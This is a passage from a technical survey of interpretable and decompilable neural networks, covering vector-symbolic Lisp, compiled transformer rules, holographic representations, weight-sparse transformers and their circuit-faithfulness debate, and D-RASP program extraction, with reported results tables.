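Lisp is an old programming language in which both programs and data are nested lists. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, define its basic functions as operations on holographic vectors. The function `cons` joins two items into a pair, `car` returns the left item, and `cdr` returns the right one:

```
cons(a, b) = L ⊗ a + R ⊗ b + φ,   scaled to length 1
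car(c)     = clean-up(c unbound by L)
cdr(c)     = clean-up(c unbound by R)
```

Here ⊗ is circular convolution, L and R are fixed random vectors that mark the left and right sides, and φ marks the result as a pair rather than a single symbol. The list (a b) is cons(a, cons(b, NIL)), where NIL marks the end. Its second item is the `car` of its `cdr`. Every pair is a sum of only three terms, and clean-up removes the noise before the next step, so errors don't build up as lists get deeper.

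This works because `cons` also adds both of its inputs to the clean-up memory. A fixed-length vector can't hold a list of unlimited length, so it holds just enough to identify the two halves, which the memory stores in full. Anyone decompiling a program also needs this memory, which grows as the program runs. The implementation uses a lookup table that compares each query with everything stored.

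A function is itself a list containing the word LAMBDA, the names of its inputs and a body. Calling the function replaces the input names in the body with values. A program can therefore build another program as a vector and run it. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly argue that the language can express any computation if its memory is large enough.

They report no training experiments. Learning programs by gradient descent would work better if similar programs had similar vectors, and they leave the design of such an encoding to future work. They also consider replacing the lookup table with a modern Hopfield network, a memory that returns a weighted blend of stored vectors:

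clean-up(p) = softmax(β × scores of p) × stored vectors

This is essentially the formula for attention. As β rises, the blend approaches a single stored vector, much as lowering the temperature makes the choices in a Transformer Program discrete.

A follow-up, *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), introduces whole numbers, encoding each by its remainders. With divisors 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 11 becomes (2, 1, 4). Adding each pair of remainders modulo its divisor gives (1, 3, 0), which represents 28. This requires no carrying between digits, unlike the layer-by-layer addition program that Lee and colleagues wrote. Another follow-up, *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!* (2025), introduces differentiable types, which guarantee that a program finishes in time polynomial in the size of its input.

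### Production rules compiled into a transformer

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues put the program in the network's weights. Their programming language consists of production rules, each with a condition and an action. The main task is to infer a template from one example and apply it to new symbols. For example, if "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", then "F G V J K L" should become "J K L V F G".

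The program first labels every symbol in the input with variables such as its position and the part of the template it belongs to. It then writes the answer one symbol at a time. If it has just written J, one rule finds the symbol right after a J in the new input, say K, and copies both K and its label. When a part ends, another rule uses the example to determine which part comes next.

The compiler turns each rule into one layer with a single attention head. The query and key test the condition, and the value carries out the action. A head reads a position only if every variable in the condition matches. If several positions qualify, it normally reads the leftmost. After each layer, a normalisation step ensures that every variable has just one value. The network has no feed-forward layers, because this task only requires moving symbols.

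The residual stream is a tensor product of variables and their values. The compiler uses one slot per value, but Smolensky and colleagues show that any perpendicular vectors of length 1 work equally well, even if they spread every variable across the whole stream. A rotated copy of a compiled network therefore still belongs to a program class, as long as the converter knows which vectors stand for which variables and values.

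Smolensky and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the template task. The table compares the compiled network with a small attention-only transformer by the percentage of answers that were completely right. The training templates had one, two or four parts, and each part was one, two or four symbols long.

| Test | Compiled rules | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Templates like those in training | 100 | 99.9 |
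| Parts of seven symbols | 100 | 71.2 |
| Templates with seven parts | 100 | 33.5 |
| Symbols rarely seen in training | 100 | 0.7 |

The compiled network had the advantage of a program written for the task and a vocabulary that already included the unusual symbols. But its perfect scores on 1,000 examples of each kind suggest that the rule language is expressive enough for this task. The tests avoid one limitation of the program, which is that each symbol may belong to only one part of a template. A formula with two division signs, for instance, needs a different symbol for each.

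The network is also large. The program takes 29 layers, many more than the trained transformers needed. At the default settings of the accompanying simulator, the stream has 41 variables with 96 slots each, or 3,936 numbers per position. With three square matrices of that width in each layer, the 29 layers have over 1.3 billion matrix entries, almost all of them zero.

Smolensky and colleagues prove that their rules can express any computation, using five rules for each instruction of a Turing machine and a block of layers that repeats until nothing changes. They stress that this result concerns what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn, and they never trained the compiled network. Training it would be awkward because its attention is discrete and because, when generating an answer, each position starts from the previous position's entire final stream. Ordinary language models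 pass on only the chosen token, which lets training process all positions at once.

### Why training failed without a projection

Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, found that networks trained through Plate's operations did no better than random guessing. The reason is that exact unbinding can greatly amplify noise. A Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a list of complex numbers, each with a magnitude r and an angle. Binding two vectors multiplies their magnitudes and adds their angles, so exact unbinding must divide by r. If one magnitude is 0.01, the division amplifies any noise there a hundredfold.

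Plate's usual remedy was an approximate inverse that only reorders the vector's entries. It reverses the angles correctly but multiplies by r where it should divide, so each part of the answer comes back r² times too large or too small. Ganesan and colleagues instead set every magnitude to 1:

π(x) = F⁻¹( F(x)ⱼ / |F(x)ⱼ| )

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ reverses it, and the division applies to each complex number j separately. Multiplying and dividing by a magnitude of 1 give the same result, so Plate's easily computed inverse becomes exact. This projection adjusts the vectors, whereas the projections in the previous section were used to search for a program.

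Ganesan and colleagues had difficulty using more than 10 pairs in a sum without it, but they report accurate queries with up to 100 times as many when they use it. In one test, scores stayed near 1 for pairs in the sum and near 0 for others, even with 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions. By the earlier formula, the noise in a single score should be about 2 at that load, so the reported scores are presumably averages over many queries.

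They then trained networks to label texts, choosing from thousands of possible labels. An ordinary network has one output per label. Theirs outputs a single vector that should equal

present ⊗ (sum of the labels that apply) + absent ⊗ (sum of the rest)

The choice of loss mattered as much as the projection. When the loss penalised the distance between the output and this target, the network again guessed at random, because training pushed it to reproduce the target's noise. The successful loss unbinds "present" from the output and checks whether this recovers the right labels.

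The table shows how often the top-ranked label was right, in percent, for networks with two hidden layers. The dataset names give the approximate number of labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary output layer | Holographic output | Weights saved in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURLex-4K | 73.4 | 77.2 | 90.0 |
| Wiki10-31K | 80.4 | 81.1 | 90.3 |
| Delicious-200K | 21.8 | 44.9 | 98.5 |
| Amazon-670K | 34.6 | 19.9 | 99.6 |

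Accuracy stayed about the same or improved until the number of labels became extremely large. On most datasets, though, the holographic networks were somewhat worse at finding rare labels.

The label vectors stayed fixed during these runs. Letting gradient descent change them made almost no difference, as long as every update passed through the projection. In the largest network on Wiki10-31K, 58.5% of the top five labels were correct with fixed vectors and 58.2% with trained ones. Without the projection, accuracy again fell to chance. Freezing the vectors seems to have little effect on accuracy, and it makes conversion easier because a converter can read a frozen vocabulary without working out what each vector has come to mean.

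The trained network still can't be converted to a program. Its output vector can be decoded into labels, but the layers that compute that vector are ordinary hidden layers with unrestricted weights.

### Binding inside ordinary networks

Other high-scoring systems also use binding in one component and leave the rest of the network unrestricted. Their results show whether binding works well as a component, but not how much performance a network loses when all of it must stay convertible.

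*Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Hrrformer, which replaces attention scores with holographic queries. The network binds each key to its value and adds all the pairs into one vector. For each position, it unbinds this vector with the position's query and compares the result with the position's value. A softmax over these similarities gives the weight on each position's value. Computation grows linearly with sequence length, rather than quadratically as in ordinary attention.

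On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, the Hrrformer averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a standard transformer and 62.0% for the best model tested, Luna-256. The Hrrformer trained for 20 passes through the data, while the others trained for 200. The comparison leaves out state-space models, a different design for long sequences that Alam and colleagues describe as highly promising. On a malware detection task, the Hrrformer reached its best accuracy, 91.0%, with inputs of 16,384 bytes, while the standard transformer had already run out of memory at half that length.

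The keys and values come from learned layers, so they aren't the independent random vectors that Plate's method assumes. This adds noise, and once again, using the unbound vectors directly resulted in random guessing. The softmax acts as a soft clean-up step, but no vocabulary defines what each key means, so there is no program to recover.

The solver in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. In these puzzles, eight pictures in a three-by-three grid follow hidden rules, and the test-taker chooses the ninth. The solver represents each object by binding four +1/−1 vectors of 512 entries, one each for type, size, colour and position. The 6,600 possible combinations form a frozen dictionary. An image network, ResNet-18, learns to turn each picture into a sum of dictionary vectors, and a second part infers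 the rules with vector operations.

The solver got 87.7% of puzzles right on the RAVEN dataset and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. Hersche and colleagues report that these scores beat all previous neural networks and systems that combine networks with symbolic rules. The solver's reasoning step was about 100 times faster than symbolic search. A successor, described in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024), learns the rules instead of using a built-in list.

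The dictionary and the rules are readable, but ResNet-18 is an ordinary network, like the digit recognisers around a compiled Cajal program. Binding also kept the image network from recognising objects whose combination of attributes was missing from the training data. The vector for a red triangle is nearly perpendicular to those for a red square and a blue triangle, so examples of red squares and blue triangles don't help the network recognise a red triangle. An encoding that also adds vectors together raised accuracy on new combinations to up to 72%.

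### Writing a trained number back into source code

*Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026), a programming language that compiles into a trainable network, comes closest to a full round trip between program and network. Its symbols are vectors from existing models, such as the 768 numbers that a text model assigns to a word. These vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of being spread randomly, so even unrelated words look similar, and multiplying the vectors entry by entry works badly.

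Sutra therefore binds by rotation. Each role gets a random rotation matrix, and reversing the rotation unbinds the filler. Leonhart tested rotation and multiplication with an 84-item vocabulary on three text models and one protein model. With 8 pairs in a sum, rotation recovered every item on all four models, while multiplication recovered between 2.5% and 87.5%. With 48 pairs, rotation recovered between 42.3% and 93.3%. In nested records, where each recovered item served as the role for the next record, accuracy was perfect for two levels but had fallen to chance by eight. The vector Lisp avoids this build-up of noise by cleaning up after every step.

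In one training experiment, a Sutra program sorted 24 words into three classes by comparing each word with three vectors, one per class. It passed the similarities through fixed formulas for AND and NOT, which are exact for the values true, false and unknown and smooth between them. Training adjusted the three vectors and a single multiplier applied to every similarity. Accuracy rose from chance (33.3%) to 100%.

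Leonhart then wrote the trained multiplier, 1.431431, into the source code as a constant and recompiled the program. With the same class vectors, the new network's outputs matched the old network's to within about 0.0000002. This part of the conversion is automatic and essentially exact.

However, training the multiplier was unnecessary. Training only the class vectors also gave 100% accuracy, while training only the multiplier left accuracy at 33.3%. The network's learning is stored in three vectors of 768 numbers each, which don't appear in the source code. Replacing each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary would make the whole program readable, and the resulting drop in accuracy would be a rounding loss. Leonhart did not try this step. Leonhart also tested the network on the words it was trained on and did not compare it with an ordinary network.

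The template task is therefore the only comparison here between a fully decompilable network and ordinary ones. Its rules were handwritten, so it provides evidence about expressiveness loss and size but not about search loss. Measuring search loss would require training a network to find such rules from examples, with its vocabulary frozen and every learned vector cleaned up at the end.

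## Weight-sparse language models and the price of readable circuits

No converter can turn the language models in this section into programs. Their weights are ordinary real numbers, and people have to work out what each part does. They belong here because researchers have tested convertible networks mostly on small tasks, so it is unclear how much performance a model that predicts text or code would lose by being made readable. Weight-sparse transformers provide measurements of that loss, though for a weaker kind of readability.

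In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly every weight is zero. A neuron in an ordinary ("dense") transformer connects to thousands of others. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network, which discourages superposition.

### Training with few connections

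The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide.

In each training step, gradient descent first updates all the weights, including those that are zero. The training procedure then keeps the entries of each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix holds 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and may keep two entries, it becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. This is the closest matrix to the original with two nonzero entries, so the procedure projects the weights themselves. The weights therefore never stay outside the sparse class for longer than one step. The drawback is that a deleted connection returns only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest connection that would otherwise survive.

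Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero, then gradually lowers the number allowed over the first half of the run. This annealing resembles the falling temperature in Transformer Programs. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Activations are also mildly sparse. At many points inside each layer, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero.

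One component stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to interpret, and the sparse weights do not have to encode which tokens often follow which.

### Measuring readability by circuit size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, which they call a circuit. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

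The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches with a straight-through method, like the one used for logic gates. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The readability score is the average number of edges in the circuit across tasks, and lower is better.

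This score measures how much there is to read, but not whether anyone can understand it. Gao and colleagues therefore also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model treats an opening bracket followed by a quote mark, `("` or `('`, as one token. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons turn these tokens into two numbers in the residual stream. One number is positive for both kinds of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head looks back to the opening quote, whatever the current token is, and copies the type. A positive result favours closing with a double quote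 and a negative one favours a single quote. In RASP, the circuit would look roughly like this:

```
is_quote = (tokens == '("') or (tokens == "('")
kind     = 1 if tokens == '("' else -1
opening  = select(is_quote, True, ==)
answer   = aggregate(opening, kind)
```

Someone has to work out this translation, and it is only approximate. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant and tested the model on all kinds of code, its loss rose by 0.000026. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant captures most of what the query does, but not all of it. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them.

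A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average also depends on the list's length. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and the full model did fail on such lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too.

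These successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because they concern the whole model's behavior on inputs the search had not used. But the circuit is less isolated than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

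Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Including zeros, the models had between about ten million and a billion weights. Their losses on Python code ranged from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, so they typically gave the correct next token a probability of between 41% and 27%. Their circuits averaged between roughly 500 and 4,000 edges.

At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A larger model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. The larger class of models also contains the smaller one, so the expressiveness loss cannot rise.

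Gao and colleagues also compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same loss on code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. But according to the paper, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices in large solid blocks, which is wasteful when nearly every entry is zero. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion by other means, a factor of 16. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues think the software could be made faster, but that these models cannot match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

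Another part of the drop in performance is closer to search loss. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training, and the training procedure probably doesn't explore the possible sets of connections well. A better procedure could reduce this part without changing the program class or the hardware. Training on additional data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so longer training alone is not enough.

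Keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and search them for patterns that larger models may share. They do not expect sparse training to produce frontier models.

### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are developing more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model connected by "bridges" to an already trained dense model. Before every attention and feed-forward layer, one bridge converts the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's, and another converts in the opposite direction.

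The training loss penalises errors in these conversions. It also penalises bad predictions from hybrids, which run the first layers of one model, convert the result through a bridge and run the remaining layers of the other. Without the hybrid term, a bridge could convert the vectors well on average and still lose details that later layers depend on.

In one test, the researchers found the number in the sparse model that represents the type of an opening quote. They gave the models a string that began with a double quote, changed the number to its usual value for a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a number that indicates whether a line of code should end with a colon, and the dense model's answer shifted in the expected direction,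 but less strongly.

These are two hand-picked changes in a four-layer model. They suggest that the two models represent some features in corresponding ways, but not that the sparse circuit fully describes how the dense model does either task. Bridges make it unnecessary to run the sparse model in practice, but it still has to be trained.

It is unclear how sparse the connections in a dense model could become. Work in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a transformer through "virtual weights", the direct connections between its features. Removing the least effective 70% of these raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even so, the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the weights in the original model.

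### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Gao and colleagues check their circuits in two main ways. A circuit still does its task when every other node is frozen at its average value, and the full model does the task badly when only the circuit's nodes are frozen. But they search for any set of nodes that gives the right answers, and such a set might work differently from the full model.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that they misrepresented the models.

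One test used a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to output "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A trustworthy method should not find a small circuit for a rule that the model has no reason to follow, though it is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes.

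For example, suppose that after a female name, one node adds 5 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 5, so they cancel out and the full model is no more likely to predict the word. If the search keeps the first node and freezes the second at an average near zero, the pruned model becomes much more likely to predict "when", a behaviour the full model lacks even though it contains both nodes.

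Drori also found that individual parts behaved differently in the pruned model than in the full one. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name in the sentence. In the pruned model it attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. One node responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. A node that detected questions in one circuit did not detect them in the full model.

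Some circuits followed a different rule from the full model. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo, the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second name. The full model could not have been relying on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used the shortcut.

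Normalisation can also inflate a circuit's performance. Before the final output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Deleting most nodes shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On the pronoun task with two names, these larger circuits followed the full model's rule more often than the original circuits in one sparse model, but less often in another.

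These results don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. But with averages, even the simple choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. Drori also stresses that the experiments show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

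The first commenter under the post, apparently a member of the OpenAI team, largely welcomed the criticism. The commenter called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since "our experiments" had generally shown the opposite. Another reply proposed a stricter test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to restore. In the invented example, the adversary would restore the node that subtracts 5, and the false preference for "when" would disappear.

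Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, the strictest available standard. Causal scrubbing requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from other, randomly chosen inputs. It also requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. In early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to meet than requiring the circuit to work with those nodes frozen at their averages.

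The dispute also affects the 16-fold figure, because that figure compares the sizes of circuits that the same pruning method found in both kinds of model. If faithful circuits are larger, the ratio could rise or fall. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a better pruning method.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested, without pruning, whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They removed one feed-forward weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model, usually Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote up to 100 candidate rules in Python. For one weight, the selected rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

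To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, those places account for 10%. A weight passes if its rule recovers at least 75% of the effect and the other places account for at most 25%. The rule can apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining what the weight does.

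The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required the average score over ten new text samples to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
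| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The difference between sparse and dense models is clear and grows under stricter testing. The workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports higher rates (17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones), which match the results of the test on one new sample. Changing the language model that wrote the rules could shift the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

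Weights that affect the loss more are easier to explain, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. In one neuron that responds to numbers, a separate rule described each of the nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass the strictest test. Some of these may have clear roles that the rules couldn't express, because the rules look only at nearby tokens and can't easily describe, for instance, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the zeros are trivially explained, which raises the explained share of all the weights in the OpenAI model to over 99%. That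 figure mostly reflects how many weights are zero.

The comparison may also be unfair to dense models, in which a single weight rarely matters much by itself and the readable units could be larger than single weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's computations can be described about as sparsely using its feed-forward neurons as using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's internal vectors.

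### Cheaper designs

Other language models give up some readability to preserve more performance. According to an online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, while circuit sparsity means that most features aren't connected to one another. Weight sparsity, which sets weights to zero, guarantees sparse connections, but at what the note calls "a terrible cost".

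Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, restrict activations and leave the weights dense. In their ParityTransformer, each feed-forward layer receives its input only through a small set of active features, chosen from a dictionary far wider than the residual stream. Storing a dictionary of that size in every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes each feature's direction from its index.

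To do this, it writes the feature's number in binary. Each entry of the direction depends on a fixed subset of the binary digits and is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For feature 5, or 101 in binary, the subset of the first and third digits contains two ones and gives a plus sign, while the first digit alone gives a minus sign. With 2,048 entries, the dot product of any two different directions is at most about 0.045, compared with 1 for identical directions.

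The search for active features starts with a small group and then considers only the children of the best matches. A child's direction is its parent's direction multiplied entry by entry by a fixed pattern of signs. Vector symbolic architectures use the same operation to bind +1/−1 vectors, but here its purpose is to speed up the search.

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens and trained dense models until they reached nearly the same loss. The dense model with 1.3 billion weights needed 3 billion tokens and the one with about 200 million needed 2.13 billion, so the ParityTransformers needed 6.7 and 9.4 times as much data. With two levels of features, they also took 1.22 and 1.47 times as long per token. Multiplying the two factors gives a total training time about 8 times that of the dense model at the larger size and 14 times at the smaller one. Mack and colleagues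 give the whole range, 8 to 14, as their estimate for the larger size.

Three billion tokens is very little data for a model with 1.3 billion weights, so the ratio could be different for fully trained models. The ParityTransformer has a smaller penalty than weight-sparse models, but it is also less readable. Changing a few of its features altered its answers more effectively than changing features found by sparse autoencoders in a dense model, but automatic descriptions of its features were less accurate. Its attention and feed-forward weights are still dense, so a list of active features doesn't explain how the model computes with them.

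Another option is to restrict how parts of the network communicate. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two, so that attention layers update one half and feed-forward layers the other. In a model with 29 million weights, keeping the attention heads fully independent raised the loss by 8% compared with a dense model. Allowing limited communication between the heads reduced the increase to 2.5%.

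The largest of these models, Steerling-8B, comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The paper concludes that the model's readable design does not reduce capability, but the other models came from different developers and used different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of data and training methods. By contrast, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that models designed to be readable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

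| Model | What the design restricts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Connections between all parts | 100–1,000 times the computation at equal capability |
| ParityTransformer | Features that feed-forward layers can read | 8–14 times the training computation at nearly equal loss |
| Dual-Stream Transformer, independent heads | Communication between attention heads | 8% higher loss |
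| Dual-Stream Transformer, limited exchange | The same, less strictly | 2.5% higher loss |

The percentages in the last two rows measure increases in loss and aren't directly comparable with the multiples above them. A language model's loss falls slowly as its training computation grows, so a dense model with an 8% higher loss might need only a fraction of the computation. Kerce and Fox's figures would be easier to compare with the others if they also included how much less computation a dense model needs to match each version.

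## Extracting programs from networks trained without constraints

The designs described so far restrict a network to make it easier to read, and most of them reduce its accuracy, make it larger or require more computation. Researchers could avoid these drawbacks if they could train an ordinary network first and decompile it afterwards. Huang and colleagues have come closest to doing this with transformers. They rewrite the whole network as a program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, and then search that program for a short part that gives the same answers.

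### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A D-RASP program starts with the variables `token`, which has a slot for each vocabulary entry, and `pos`, which has a slot for each position. Its `select` operation scores pairs of positions using a table of real numbers, whereas `select` in RASP only marks each pair true or false. `aggregate` then turns the scores into attention weights. A new operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

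The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. At the start, it is the token's vector plus the position's vector. An attention head multiplies a query made from this sum by a key made from the same kind of sum, and the product expands into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the full translation is:

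```
  s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
  s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
  s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
  s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
* a1 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, token)
  a2 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, pos)
  m  = elementwise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
  logits1 = project(token)
  logits2 = project(pos)
* logits3 = project(a1)
  logits4 = project(a2)
  logits5 = project(m)
* prediction = softmax(logits1+...+logits5)
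```

The asterisks mark what is left after pruning for the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string. Without the four selectors, `a1` averages evenly over the string, so it holds each letter's share of the string. The letter with the largest share gets the highest score.

This translation also avoids the problem of rotated coordinates. The table in the first line is the product of the token vectors and the head's query and key matrices. Rotating the stream changes the vectors and matrices, but the rotations cancel in the product, so the conversion doesn't require identifying what each direction represents.

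Normalisation is harder to deal with. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the stream by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The division mixes the contributions, because a change in the position's part of the stream also changes the scaling of the token's part. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a learned constant. The network's answers stay almost the same if the standard deviation hardly varies between inputs, but large variation changes them and makes the decompilation fail.

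The full translation grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with four heads per layer, every variable gains four new versions, one for each head. Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward layer into parts with one input each, which doubles the total, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Four layers turn 2 variables into 20,000. The number of selectors grows even faster because they pair variables with one another. The last layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selectors, which account for nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines mentioned earlier. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

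### Pruning the program

The pruning method avoids writing out the full program by starting with the connections between whole heads and layers, and it gives each connection a trainable gate. Training minimises the difference between the pruned and original networks' output probabilities, plus a penalty for every connection kept. When a gate closes, its connection passes on a learned constant instead of its usual signal. The method then expands only the surviving connections into separate variables, prunes those, and then prunes the selectors.

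Next, the method replaces the remaining tables and functions, where possible, with items from a small library. A table might become "same token" or "previous position", and a function might become "keep only the largest entry". If no item fits a table, further training pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers. If no item fits a function, it remains a small neural network, and a person has to work out what it does from sample inputs. In the published programs, library items replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feed-forward functions, so most operations still contain learned numbers.

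Stronger penalties produce shorter programs that match the network less closely. Huang and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the shortest program that reached their 90% threshold.

### A program for nested brackets

One network learned to process strings with a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep. At each position it had to output every symbol that could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Its extracted program has four lines:

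```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

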